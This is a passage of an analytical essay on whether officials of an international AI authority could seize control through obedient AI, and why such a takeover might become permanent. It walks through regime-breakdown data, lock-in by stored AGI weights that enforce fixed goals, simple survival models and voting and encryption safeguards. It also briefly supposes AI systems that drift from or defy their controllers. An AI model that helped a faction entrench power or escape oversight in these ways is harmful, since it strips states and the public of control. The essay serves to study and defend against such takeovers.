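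This is a good argument about the governments, but it applies much less to the staff. A director-general is one person, so there is no majority of better-behaved colleagues to offset a bad choice. If each served one or two four-year terms, an authority would have five to ten directors-general over forty years. If each had a 2 per cent chance of being willing to seize power, the chance that at least one would be willing is 10 to 18 per cent, not counting engineers. MacAskill's reasoning also covers only democracies, but China would hold one of the two seats on MIRI's council.

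The job might also attract ambitious people, since it would be among the most powerful in the world. Davidson thinks that very many people want more power and that some of them will end up in control of AI. But the states would choose the director-general, and under a consensus rule each government could veto any candidate who seemed likely to defy it, though it could not veto individual engineers. The rule favours cautious compromise candidates, which makes an overreaching director-general less likely but may also put in charge a figurehead whom a technical faction could manage.

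Fear of the AI might deter some plotters. Filan suggested to Davidson that anyone who built a secretly loyal AI should worry that it had secret aims of its own. Even a one-in-twenty chance of helping AI to take over might seem too high to someone with a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because a company already deploying the model would have accepted most of that risk. Filan's argument is stronger for an international authority, whose staff would probably take the danger of uncontrolled AI more seriously than most executives do.

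But the same seriousness could also give officials a motive to seize power. Reeves acted because he feared what the Pentagon would do with his technology, and in another of Forethought's scenarios, officers stage a coup because they believe the civilian government will fatally damage national security. Officials of an AI authority could have a stronger reason. Suppose a member gives notice of withdrawal and plainly intends to resume the race, or the council votes to lift the limits before anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe. A director-general who shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would believe that obeying the states might kill everyone, and could defy them in the name of the treaty's purpose of reducing the risk of human extinction. Background checks for greed or vanity would not screen out such a person. Because the states would want a director-general who took the danger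 seriously, they would be choosing from the people most likely to have this fear.

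## Why a takeover might never be reversed

Several writers on AI and the long-term future think that if a director-general seized the authority, even to save the world from superintelligence, the member states might never see that rule end. The director-general would still grow old, quarrel with colleagues and make enemies, and people have outlasted a great many autocrats. But obedient AI could prevent most of the ways in which autocracies have ended, and worldwide power could prevent the remaining one.

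### Irreversible control and long control

Control is irreversible if the people who lost it never get it back. A ruler with a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling each year will probably last for centuries, but their control is not irreversible because they will eventually fall. People living under such a ruler might be unable to tell whether the control is irreversible.

If someone inside the authority seized power, that person's fall would not necessarily return control of the authority to the states. If one engineer overthrew another and took command of the same AI, the states would still have no say. Their exclusion could therefore last much longer than any one person's rule.

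Researchers usually call this kind of permanence "lock-in". In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman count a feature of the world as locked in once uncertainty about its long-run outcome drops sharply. MacAskill, who quotes their definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), finds the word awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas some of his cases involve powerful people who could change course at any time but never do. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily have gone another way, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably makes the future better or worse. A director-general who could return control of the authority to its member states but never chose to would fit his description, and the states' loss would be just as permanent as if that choice were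 impossible.

### How autocracies have ended

Djuve, Knutsen and Wig write in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (2018) that "all political regimes eventually die". Their data cover more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, between 1789 and 2016. The most common endings were coups and changes guided by the people already in power, as when an autocracy liberalises from within.

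A regime's measured length depends partly on what researchers count as its end. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, while Djuve and colleagues split this period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Across the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues find 925 regimes, about twice as many as Geddes and colleagues.

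The narrower dataset, which follows 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010, is more useful here because it separates the fall of a leader from the fall of a regime. Leaving out natural deaths and foreign invasions, Geddes and colleagues found that a monarch had about a 5 per cent chance of losing power in any year, while the monarchy itself had a 2 per cent chance of ending. Military rulers whose fellow officers could restrain them had a 16 to 20 per cent chance of losing power in any year, and their regimes had about a 13 per cent chance of ending.

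Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down were replaced by another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. In an international authority, the equivalent of democracy would be the states regaining control. If the pattern carried over, which nobody can know, most usurpers who fell would be replaced by someone else the states could not control.

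Autocrats have lost power in four main ways, and AI would affect each of them differently.

**Death and succession.** According to *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018), a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if the dictator has gathered great personal power. A director-general whose AI obeyed nobody else would be a dictator of that kind. But the AI could make the crisis less severe by obeying a named heir as soon as the ruler died, or by continuing to enforce the dead ruler's instructions.

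**Defection of the inner circle.** Coups accounted for 246 of 374 cases in which leaders lost office irregularly, according to figures in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*. The same data suggest that usurpers are especially vulnerable. Of the 308 leaders who came to power irregularly between 1945 and 2015, 51 per cent also lost it irregularly, compared with 14.5 per cent of those who entered office regularly. A world ruler would face the same threat, since they too would have colleagues. But if AI did the work of the guards, officers and clerks, few people would be left whose defection mattered.

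Revolts succeed when soldiers refuse to shoot at crowds, but obedient AI would follow the order. A worldwide takeover would make revolt harder still, because no friendly country would be left to give rebels money or shelter.

Obedient AI does not protect a ruler from defeat by a stronger foreign power, which may have obedient AI of its own. A ruler is safe from such a defeat only if no capable outside opponents remain.

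| How rule ends | Does obedient AI remove it? | Does global reach remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Partly | Partly, since heirs see no freer country |
| Defection of the inner circle | Mostly, if one person commands the AI | No |
| Revolt | Mostly | Partly, since rebels lose foreign help |
| Defeat from outside | No | Yes |

To make their control irreversible, officials who seized an international authority would have to indefinitely stop every state capable of rebuilding from catching up. A state that still had its territory, engineers and a chip factory could rebuild its strength for twenty years and then challenge them again. Seizing the authority would not automatically give the officials the global reach to prevent this.

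### A world without outsiders

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined what happens when no outsiders remain. He defines totalitarian regimes as those that try to remake human behaviour and control nearly everything to do it. The main examples did not last long, and he asks whether that was inherent in them or luck.

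Caplan thinks past totalitarian regimes ended largely through luck. Hitler's regime fell within thirteen years because he started a war and lost it. He faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals had wanted a less aggressive policy. Stalin and Mao fought fewer wars of conquest and died in power. Their successors relaxed the system, although it had not become unworkable. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. The reforms came from new leaders. Khrushchev freed most of the slave labourers, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of hand.

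Succession was the weak point of totalitarian regimes, which Caplan attributes to the existence of other countries. Senior party members could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, so they lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut the world out, as North Korea does, but it then stops learning from its neighbours, falls behind them and may become vulnerable to them. A world state would face neither problem, because its future leaders would have nothing better to compare it with and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. Stagnation might even make the regime more secure, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against only those changes that threaten it.

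This is why Caplan worries less about better surveillance than about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose secret sceptics or medicine that keeps a leader alive. In a summary on his blog, Econlib (2005), he names movement towards world government as the great political danger. He gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and rose to 25 per cent if only one country remained. He admits that these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference between the lowest and highest shows how much his argument depends on whether other countries exist outside the regime.

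Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the book's editors, objected to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from tyranny better than separate states do. Caplan answered that a world government would begin democratically but might not stay that way. Bostrom also objected that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest without anybody voting for it. Caplan thought modern communications would make it very hard for one country to keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. An authority that develops AI would weaken this reply, because its members would have promised by treaty not to copy its discoveries.

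Caplan's theory fits an AI authority imperfectly. The authority's officials would not need to remake anyone's character, and they might leave schools, courts and taxes alone as long as nobody trained a forbidden model. Most people would then have little reason to resist them. But Caplan also imagines a global environmental agency that has to run much of its members' domestic policy to do its job, and gradually becomes a political union. An authority that decided who could use the world's large datacentres might expand in the same way.

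*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a more abstract account. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks one will probably form eventually, and that a good one would have advantages, such as the ability to end arms races.

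Bostrom argues that a bad singleton would lack the checks that limit the harm a bad state can do. Other states can overtake or invade a bad state, its people can emigrate, and foreign technology and examples can spread into it. He suggests that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from inside. A restricting authority seized by its officials would fall well short of a singleton, since governments would still collect taxes, run police forces and arm themselves. A developing authority with a decisive strategic advantage could become one.

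### How AI could preserve a ruler's goals

Bostrom and Caplan leave open how a regime could keep the same goals for thousands of years. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies a mechanism. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years or more. MacAskill restates their argument with the example of a dominant world power that wants to make a constitution permanent. It would take four steps:

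1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the means of enforcement. It might run the country itself, or every military and police AI might obey the constitution, bring disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building disloyal systems.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in several places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that systems which have since learned and changed still have the same goals.

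Human institutions drift because each generation reinterprets what it inherits. A regime could prevent this by storing an AI model and asking it what the founding rules mean, since the model would give the first generation's answer every time. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

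Keeping the copies intact is the easy part, because computers can compare digital copies and correct any errors. If five sites each had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing their copy in a given year, and the surviving sites replaced any lost copy, the chance of all five failing in the same year would be one in ten billion (0.01⁵). But a worldwide disaster or a well-planned attack might destroy all five at once. If such an event had a one-in-a-million chance each year, it would be ten thousand times as likely as five separate accidents. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this limit, claiming that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent opponent could interrupt such an institution. Whether any such opponent would remain depends on how power is distributed, not on how well the copies are stored.

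An authority's officials would already have much of this machinery. Enforcement AI would be instructed to uphold the treaty and able to stop forbidden training. States might have legitimate reasons to want the arrangement to be permanent. MacAskill suggests that two countries could bind themselves with a treaty that AGI enforces, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it. But if a faction altered the treaty's text before the engineers stored the copies, the system would preserve the altered version just as reliably.

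MacAskill adds other ways rulers could lock in the future. Digital minds don't age, so a ruler like Stalin who could train a close imitation of himself might fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Rulers could also design the next generation of minds to approve of them, which would leave little need for surveillance. Fewer shocks would disturb their plans, because AI could forecast droughts and epidemics, and inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was little left to invent. He isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it reasonably likely that events within the lifetimes of people alive today will have effects that last as long as civilisation does.

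### The mathematics of removal

A simple model shows what permanence requires. Let *h* be the yearly chance that somebody removes the ruler. If *h* never changes, the chance that the ruler is still in power after *t* years is

exp(−*h* × *t*)

If a ruler faces a constant yearly risk *h* of losing power, the chance of still ruling falls to one half after about 0.69/*h* years, which is the median length of rule. At 5 per cent a year, roughly the rate for monarchs in the data of Geddes and colleagues, the median is 14 years. At 0.1 per cent it is 690 years. However small *h* is, the chance of still ruling keeps shrinking towards zero, so the ruler always loses power eventually.

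Rule can be permanent only if the yearly chance of removal falls, and falls fast enough. Suppose it starts at *h*₀ and shrinks continuously at a rate *k*. All the risk the ruler will ever face then adds up to *h*₀/*k*, which is a finite amount, and the chance that nobody ever removes the ruler is

exp(−*h*₀/*k*)

If the yearly chance of reversal starts at 5 per cent and shrinks at 10 per cent a year, the chance that the takeover is never reversed is exp(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. The next table gives the result for other inputs.

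| Yearly chance at the start | Shrinks at 2% a year | At 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| 20% | under 0.01% | 2% | 14% | 37% |

All these inputs are illustrative. The two starting values resemble the historical rates for monarchs and for military rulers, but nobody has evidence of how quickly AI would reduce those rates, and the result depends heavily on that speed.

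The model also suggests that resistance is most likely to succeed early. In the 61 per cent example, 39 per cent of rulers eventually fall, more than two thirds of them within the first ten years. A ruler still in power after ten years has an 83 per cent chance of never falling.

MacAskill describes a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which the leaders of a world government first make themselves very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then another 40, and so on. Their power could become permanent even though they had no way to make it permanent at the start.

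Whether a takeover lasts for ever depends on how likely its leaders are to survive each stage. Suppose each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one. The yearly risk roughly halves with each stage, but they will still fall eventually because the risk per stage stays the same. They have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten stages, about 10,000 years, and a 51 per cent chance of lasting thirteen, about 82,000 years. If the chance of failure also halves with each stage, from 5 per cent to 2.5 and so on, they have about a 90 per cent chance of ruling for ever. To people living under them, 82,000 years would be as bad as for ever. The difference matters mainly to those who care about the very distant future, as MacAskill does.

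A single danger that never fades is enough to prevent permanent rule. If the ruler with a 61 per cent chance of ruling for ever also faces a constant 0.1 per cent yearly risk of losing power, that chance drops to zero and the median length of rule is about 190 years. Objections to the claim that control could be irreversible can be judged by whether they identify such a danger and whether it would return power to the states.

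### What might still end it

Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed lock-in as a weak point of that argument and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says a totalitarian regime could last indefinitely, but judges it less likely than some other catastrophes.

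No regime has ever proved permanent, which is an obvious reason to doubt that a takeover would be. MacAskill replies that history could still settle into one state, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a long time and then stops in one slot. Past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values and had rivals abroad, and he expects technology to remove those limits. The reply is partly right, because past rates of collapse come from a world without obedient AI and can't be assumed to hold. But the analogy shows only that history could settle, and the evidence that it would do so under a usurper is entirely theoretical.

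**The ruler might hand power back.** A director-general who can give the AI new orders can also order it to obey the council again. MacAskill accepts that even a world dictator might choose to give up power, though he thinks a dictator who never has to hear an opposing view is less likely to reflect. A ruler may also fear punishment after stepping down. Geddes and colleagues report that 69 per cent of dictators with wide personal power faced exile, prison or death after losing office, and that even when democracy followed, only 36 per cent escaped punishment. The states could offer a safe retirement, but this would work only if the ruler believed them.

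A ruler could prevent a later change of heart by telling the AI to refuse all amendments to its instructions. But the ruler would then lose command of the only thing keeping them in power, and would have to trust that the instructions contained no mistakes. Most rulers would probably keep the ability to change their orders. As long as they do, there is some chance each year that they will hand back control, and that chance need not shrink over time. A ruler might therefore still choose to reverse the takeover, although the states could do little to bring that about.

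**Death and succession.** MacAskill expects research by advanced AI to extend lives greatly or even abolish ageing. A director-general who seized power at 55 might have thirty years to wait for this, which may be enough if AI speeds up medicine as much as MacAskill expects. Appointing an heir is a less speculative solution, but it brings back Caplan's succession problem in a new form. While Khrushchev had to work with other leading communists, who eventually removed him, an heir who inherited perfectly obedient AI could quickly return the authority to the states, and no hard-liner could prevent it.

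If each heir had a 10 per cent chance of returning control, a figure chosen purely for illustration, control would more likely than not be returned within seven successions (1 − 0.9⁷ is about 52 per cent), or roughly two centuries. But the usurper could choose heirs carefully, perhaps with AI that had studied them for years, and could leave the AI orders that no heir may change. The objection therefore holds only if a mortal ruler trusts an heir rather than leaving AI in charge with fixed instructions. With AI in charge, nobody alive could alter the authority's rules, not even the usurper's own allies.

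**AI systems drift or fail.** Reloading a stored original is a good way to correct gradual drift, but it also restores the original's mistakes. A model trained in the 2030s would have to judge technologies and disputes that its designers never imagined, and even a faithful copy might give a confident and disastrous answer. Its designers may also have misjudged its goals from the start, and reloading it would not fix that. These dangers could end an official's rule, but they would not necessarily help the states, because a system that stopped obeying its ruler would be unlikely to start obeying the council. If the system broke down instead, the states would have a chance to regain control.

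**Inner circles split.** This objection depends on who commands the AI. If one person does, quarrelling colleagues can't do much. If a faction shares command, perhaps because each member holds part of a key, every member can obstruct the others. The closest historical parallel is the military regimes in the data of Geddes and colleagues, where officers could restrain the leader. Those leaders lost power more often than any other kind. A losing member might also offer a key to the states in return for protection. Most splits would probably still leave a smaller group in command, and once one person held all the keys, splits would no longer threaten that control. Splits are therefore a real risk to the takeover in its early years, but a poor reason to expect that control could never become permanent.

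**Distant settlements break away.** Space settlements would protect freedom only if independent groups had founded them before the takeover, and even then the states on Earth would need their help to regain control of the authority. On Bostrom's definition, even a world government is not a singleton if independent space colonies exist within reach of Earth. A settlement around another star might be very hard to conquer, and could keep alive the example of a different society. But a ruler who controlled the launches could send copies of the same enforcement AI everywhere, and distance would protect those settlements too if they were founded first. MacAskill estimates that the energy the Sun gives off in minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, carrying AI that could build an industry on arrival. Resources within the solar system would matter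 sooner. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company that grabbed unclaimed resources there could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority, since the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

States might recover their power and reverse the takeover. This is the most practical objection in the case of an international authority, because its officials would begin surrounded by hostile governments. They could use the treaty's ban on large training runs to keep those governments weak, but the ban would become steadily less effective as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for training. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take less than 2 × 10²¹ after ten years, which 16 H100s could perform in little more than a day. A government that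 continued its research in secret might hide a cluster that size in a basement.

The officials could respond with closer surveillance, and their own AI would also be improving, probably faster. If it became good enough to find every hidden cluster and disarm any government that resisted, the risk from the states would fade and the officials' control could become irreversible. If the officials held only a restricting authority, they would have to stay ahead of governments with armies and intelligence services year after year, and a single failure would be enough to end their control.

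## Whether an international authority is more exposed than a government or a company

An official who seized control of an international authority that develops AI might be impossible to remove, but so might a president or chief executive with sole command of superintelligence. Unless the world stops building ever more capable AI, somebody will have to control it. The danger from an authority's officials is therefore a stronger or weaker reason not to create one, depending on who would otherwise control the AI.

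### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it, if AI research sped up enough to give the project a decisive strategic advantage. The project could still hand the model weights to political leaders or publish them, but nobody could force it to.

How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the fast improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can achieve without outside suppliers. Nobody knows any of this yet, as Forethought admits.

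A company is the least likely of the organisations that might build AGI to become a world government. Its own government has far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over once it looks dangerous. A government that builds AGI has no higher authority over it, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until it shared the weights. Those threats would work less well on a coalition, because it would have greater combined strength and fewer potential enemies.

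That strength is mostly an advantage while the member governments stay in charge. If the authority's officials tried to seize power from the members, however, few strong countries would be left outside to help. The members would have to defend themselves with whatever armies, chips and AI they had kept outside the officials' control.

MacAskill's Intelsat plan would leave Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, out of the founding members because he hopes its absence will make China more likely to join. While Taiwan stayed outside, the project's officials would depend on a supplier they didn't control, which would be a useful check on their power.

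### Why several governments might be safer than one

Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies, largely because it fears the alternatives more. A company's AGI would by default follow either the chief executive or whoever governs the company. Corporate governance exists to run businesses, and nobody has tested it on political power. Even if the chief executive obeyed the largest shareholders, control would rest with a tiny part of society. Forethought also doubts that a private project would stay private, because it expects the company's home government to step in and hastily set up a national project without other countries.

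The members of a coalition can also restrain one another. Forethought roughly estimates that going from one person in charge to a hundred million people with a say multiplies the number of people represented by 10⁸, while opening a coalition of democracies to the whole world multiplies it by only about another ten. The second figure is about right for MacAskill's nine founding countries, which have roughly 760 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. But a director-general who seized the authority would undo the entire gain in representation, which is a reason to guard against officials at least as carefully as against governments.

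Forethought worries that a body open to every country would be more prone to authoritarianism. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent. This is weak evidence about an authority's staff, because respondents were judging how to run their own countries and would not hire the authority's engineers.

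MacAskill's comparison of the options, written for Forethought, is more hesitant. He thinks an international project would restrain each country better than an American one, and might have a larger lead over competitors, which would allow it to slow down at dangerous moments. (The same lead would give a disloyal director-general exclusive access to the most advanced AI.) He also fears that it would be more bureaucratic, and that involving more countries would make secrets harder to keep. Compared with well-regulated companies, he lists the concentration and abuse of power among its disadvantages, and calls this one of his main hesitations. So he recommends an authority that develops AI, but doesn't claim that it would be less exposed to this risk than well-regulated companies.

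### Whether to stop first

Scher and colleagues address the objection that their treaty would enable authoritarianism. They concede that someone could abuse its central features, such as concentrating chips in known places, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers, but they think the present course is much more dangerous. They argue that a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that if the superintelligence does what its makers want, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" will control the most powerful technology in the world. Halting development, they argue, would give everyone else time to set up better institutions.

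This argument should appeal most to people who are more confident than Scher and colleagues that AI will stay obedient. One to ten people can rule through superintelligence only if it obeys them, and Scher and colleagues don't expect companies to learn how to ensure that in time. They think it more likely that everyone dies, which is a far stronger reason for a treaty than fear of dictators. Someone who expects AI to obey has less reason to fear extinction but more reason to worry about rule by those few people.

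Most of the powers in the draft treaty that are acknowledged to be open to abuse would belong to national governments. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research that the treaty would ban, and a government that kept a list of them could use it against critics. The authority's own officials would gain much less, because the draft gives them no force of their own.

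The longer-term danger is what might follow the halt, which could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending it might be a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. An authority set up to restrict AI could therefore end up creating an authority that develops it, or becoming one itself. Its staff would be the obvious people to run the new project, since they would already know where the chips were and what the banned research had found. States would have years during the halt to prepare for this change, and they might use the time well or just get used to trusting the staff.

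### What companies and governments have that an authority would lack

A company's customers and engineers can leave for a competitor. A democracy has courts, elections, journalists, and army officers sworn to uphold a constitution. Forethought calls democratic governance the best approach to political power that anyone has tried.

A new authority would have hardly any of this. Few voters would know the director-general's name, and crowds would be unlikely to gather at a datacentre to defend the executive council's rights. Staff would owe their loyalty to a treaty that might be only a few years old.

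A director-general would lack most of what makes a president dangerous. A president who stages a self-coup already commands an army and a police force, collects taxes and can claim to speak for the nation. Many officials will go along because they are used to following the president's orders. A director-general would have to acquire all this, and could do so only if the authority had powerful AI.

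Leaders can also gain power without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, imagined a future United States that still holds elections. The parties use big technology companies' AI to help choose candidates, so the candidates approve of what the companies are doing. Nobody has a job, and people vote for whoever promises the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. She expects wealth and the public's declining understanding of events to matter as well as open power grabs.

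A company could gain power this way more easily than an authority could. An authority has no candidates to promote, and under MacAskill's plan its profits would go to its investors, mostly governments. But public confusion would help an authority's officials too, perhaps more than it would help a president, because so few people would have followed their work.

In the 80,000 Hours scenario about Apex AI, which Hadshar also wrote, the company needed to capture only one body because the US government had put all American AI development under that body. If an international authority had a monopoly, a faction would likewise need to capture only one body, but would gain control on a larger scale.

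Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model would give the world a stake in AGI without creating a new international body. Companies building AGI would sell shares to investors worldwide, with stronger corporate governance and regulation by the host country's government. There would be no director-general, and each company would still have a government above it and possibly rivals beside it. The weakness is the host government. If an American president took over a company's datacentres, its foreign shareholders could sue, but they would have no switches and no share of the encrypted weights. Bostrom accepts that the model would not ensure safety or fairness by itself.

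### A numerical estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The pseudonymous post, dated 26 November, also appeared in Forethought's newsletter. Its figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide.

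More than half of the risk involves a head of government. nonplus thinks the two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy teaming up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 percentage points, mostly because, as Forethought argues, governments can watch companies and stop them.

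Neither of the two largest routes runs through an international body. If the routes don't overlap, heads of government account for more than 11.5 of the 23 points and company leaders for 8, which leaves less than 3.5 points for all other routes, including any through an international body. A seizure by an authority's officials with a president's backing might be counted under heads of government.

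However, a small figure would not show that an authority was safe, because it would partly reflect how unlikely states are to create one. If there were a 5 per cent chance that states set up a developing authority, and a few officials then had an even chance of seizing it and controlling the future, that route would add only 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. But once the authority existed, the risk from its officials alone would be 50 per cent, more than twice the overall figure that nonplus gives.

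### Whether international bodies are too weak to matter

A sceptic may think that none of this matters, because states have never given an international body enough force to defy them. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed a UN authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The IAEA, founded in 1957, can inspect nuclear sites but has no power to force states to comply. In 1952 six Western European governments signed a treaty to create a common army, but the French parliament blocked it two years later. Fear of AI may not persuade states to give up control of force either, since fear of atomic war and of a Soviet invasion did not.

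States have been more willing to give international bodies powers other than force. In 1951 the same six governments created the European Coal and Steel Community, whose High Authority could make binding decisions about two industries that every army needed, and could fine companies that disobeyed. It had no police and relied on national authorities to collect the fines. States recovering from a war were thus willing to let an international body govern strategic industries, as long as they kept the means of coercion.

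In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill accepts that much of what he wants countries to do, such as threatening to cut off America's supply of chips unless it shares control of AGI, is far from anything they would consider today. But he sees no reason to assume that governments would go on behaving as they do now if they knew AGI was close, because they would also know that they might lose all their power if another country built it first. Scher and colleagues likewise wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but that their leaders might act if they understood the danger.

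These are predictions about how frightened governments would behave, and MacAskill doubts that the conditions most favourable to his plan will arise. He thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders believe that AI research is about to accelerate dramatically. But he thinks they are more likely to see AI as they would electricity or the internet, as very important but not about to transform the world within a few years.

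But states might create a developing authority to share costs. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if present trends continue, and even the United States might want help paying for that. This weakens the sceptic's objection considerably, because parliaments that would never vote for a world army might well vote for a research project whose AI might later be able to do much of what an army does. The objection still holds against a restricting authority with its own weapons, because states would have to hand those over knowingly.

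The sceptic's point also offers limited reassurance. If states refuse to create a strong authority, the most advanced AI will stay with companies and national governments, where nonplus finds most of the danger.

### The chance of a seizure and the chance that it lasts

The published estimates measure different things. Davidson estimates a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, whether or not it lasts, while Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government that lasts at least a thousand years. A group controls humanity's future, in nonplus's sense, only if it takes power and keeps it. A fair comparison between an authority and its alternatives therefore has to separate the chance that somebody seizes control from the chance that nobody ever reverses it.

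Suppose five companies or governments are building frontier AI, and each faces a 4 per cent chance that a small group inside it will seize control. Only one seizure in ten would be permanent, because the other four projects could still resist. If an international authority that develops the AI itself replaced all five and faced the same 4 per cent chance, six seizures in ten would be permanent, because no rival project would be left. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the five projects' risks are independent.

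| | Five separate projects | One developing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one seizure | 18% | 4% |
| Chance that a given seizure is permanent | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of a permanent seizure | 2.0% | 2.4% |

A seizure is less than a quarter as likely under the authority, because there is one project to seize instead of five. However, a permanent seizure is slightly more likely. With these inputs, the authority would reduce both risks only if fewer than about half of seizures were permanent.

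Neither of the authority's two figures is fixed. If the member states really shared control, with inspectors in every datacentre, the chance of a seizure might fall well below 4 per cent. If one government could outvote the rest on most matters, as the United States could under MacAskill's plan, the chance might fall less, because an official could escape most of the supervision by winning over or deceiving that government alone.

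Whether a seizure would be permanent depends more on what the member states keep for themselves. States that kept recent models, their own chips and armies that could fight without the authority's software would have a reasonable chance of reversing it. But the more of these they kept, the more easily one of them could leave and restart the AI race, and preventing that race is one of the main reasons for giving the authority a monopoly.

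The estimate that only one seizure in ten would be permanent with five projects depends on the five staying close together. If one pulled far ahead, as Forethought thinks possible, whoever controlled it might be as hard to remove as a usurper in the authority, and there would still be five places where a seizure could begin. If the share of permanent seizures rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the five projects together would have a 4 per cent chance of a permanent seizure, and the authority would be clearly safer.

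A restricting authority could do better than a government or a company on both counts for as long as the halt lasted. Its officials would have little to seize, and the states could take back what they seized. Companies and governments would also have no superintelligence with which to make a coup permanent. But if the halt collapsed, the race would resume among states that still had their chips and had come to distrust one another over the years. The leading state might have an even better chance of getting far ahead.

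## Safeguards and what each would stop

Whether the member states could reverse a takeover depends mostly on what they have kept for themselves. Every proposed safeguard can therefore be tested against the same scenario, in which the council has dismissed the director-general, who refuses to leave and whom the AI still obeys. The test is who could stop the AI, and with what.

### Votes

MacAskill's Forethought plan would require major decisions to have two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what limits to place on the AI's instructions. A director-general with the support of only one government therefore couldn't lawfully change whom the AI obeys.

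The vote shares don't quite work as intended. The United States gets 52 per cent and the other eight founders share 15. Another 10 per cent is for countries that keep to the rules without joining, and later investors can buy the remaining 23. If those last 33 points don't count until somebody takes them up, the United States starts with 52 votes out of 67, or 78 per cent, and passes the two-thirds mark alone. If they do count, all nine founders together have 67 per cent, so a motion that no newer member supported would fail if even one average-sized founder withheld its vote. The safeguard therefore depends mostly on the rule about six founders, which MacAskill's draft treaty text omits. An ambitious official would notice this, though a redraft could easily fix it.

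His list of major decisions does not include dismissing the director-general, so a simple majority would presumably be enough, which would leave the choice to Washington. Bustani's removal is a warning against making dismissal that easy for one large contributor, but a six-founder rule would also protect a director-general who deserved to go. States could avoid part of this problem by treating suspension of access separately from dismissal. They could let any three founders suspend the director-general's passwords and signing powers for two weeks while an independent panel heard the case. This would take command of the AI away from a dishonest director-general and interrupt an honest one's work only briefly, provided that someone else controlled the passwords.

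After a vote, the staff and the host governments know whose orders are valid, but they still need a way to act on it, because the vote itself doesn't stop a machine.

### Weights encrypted in nine parts

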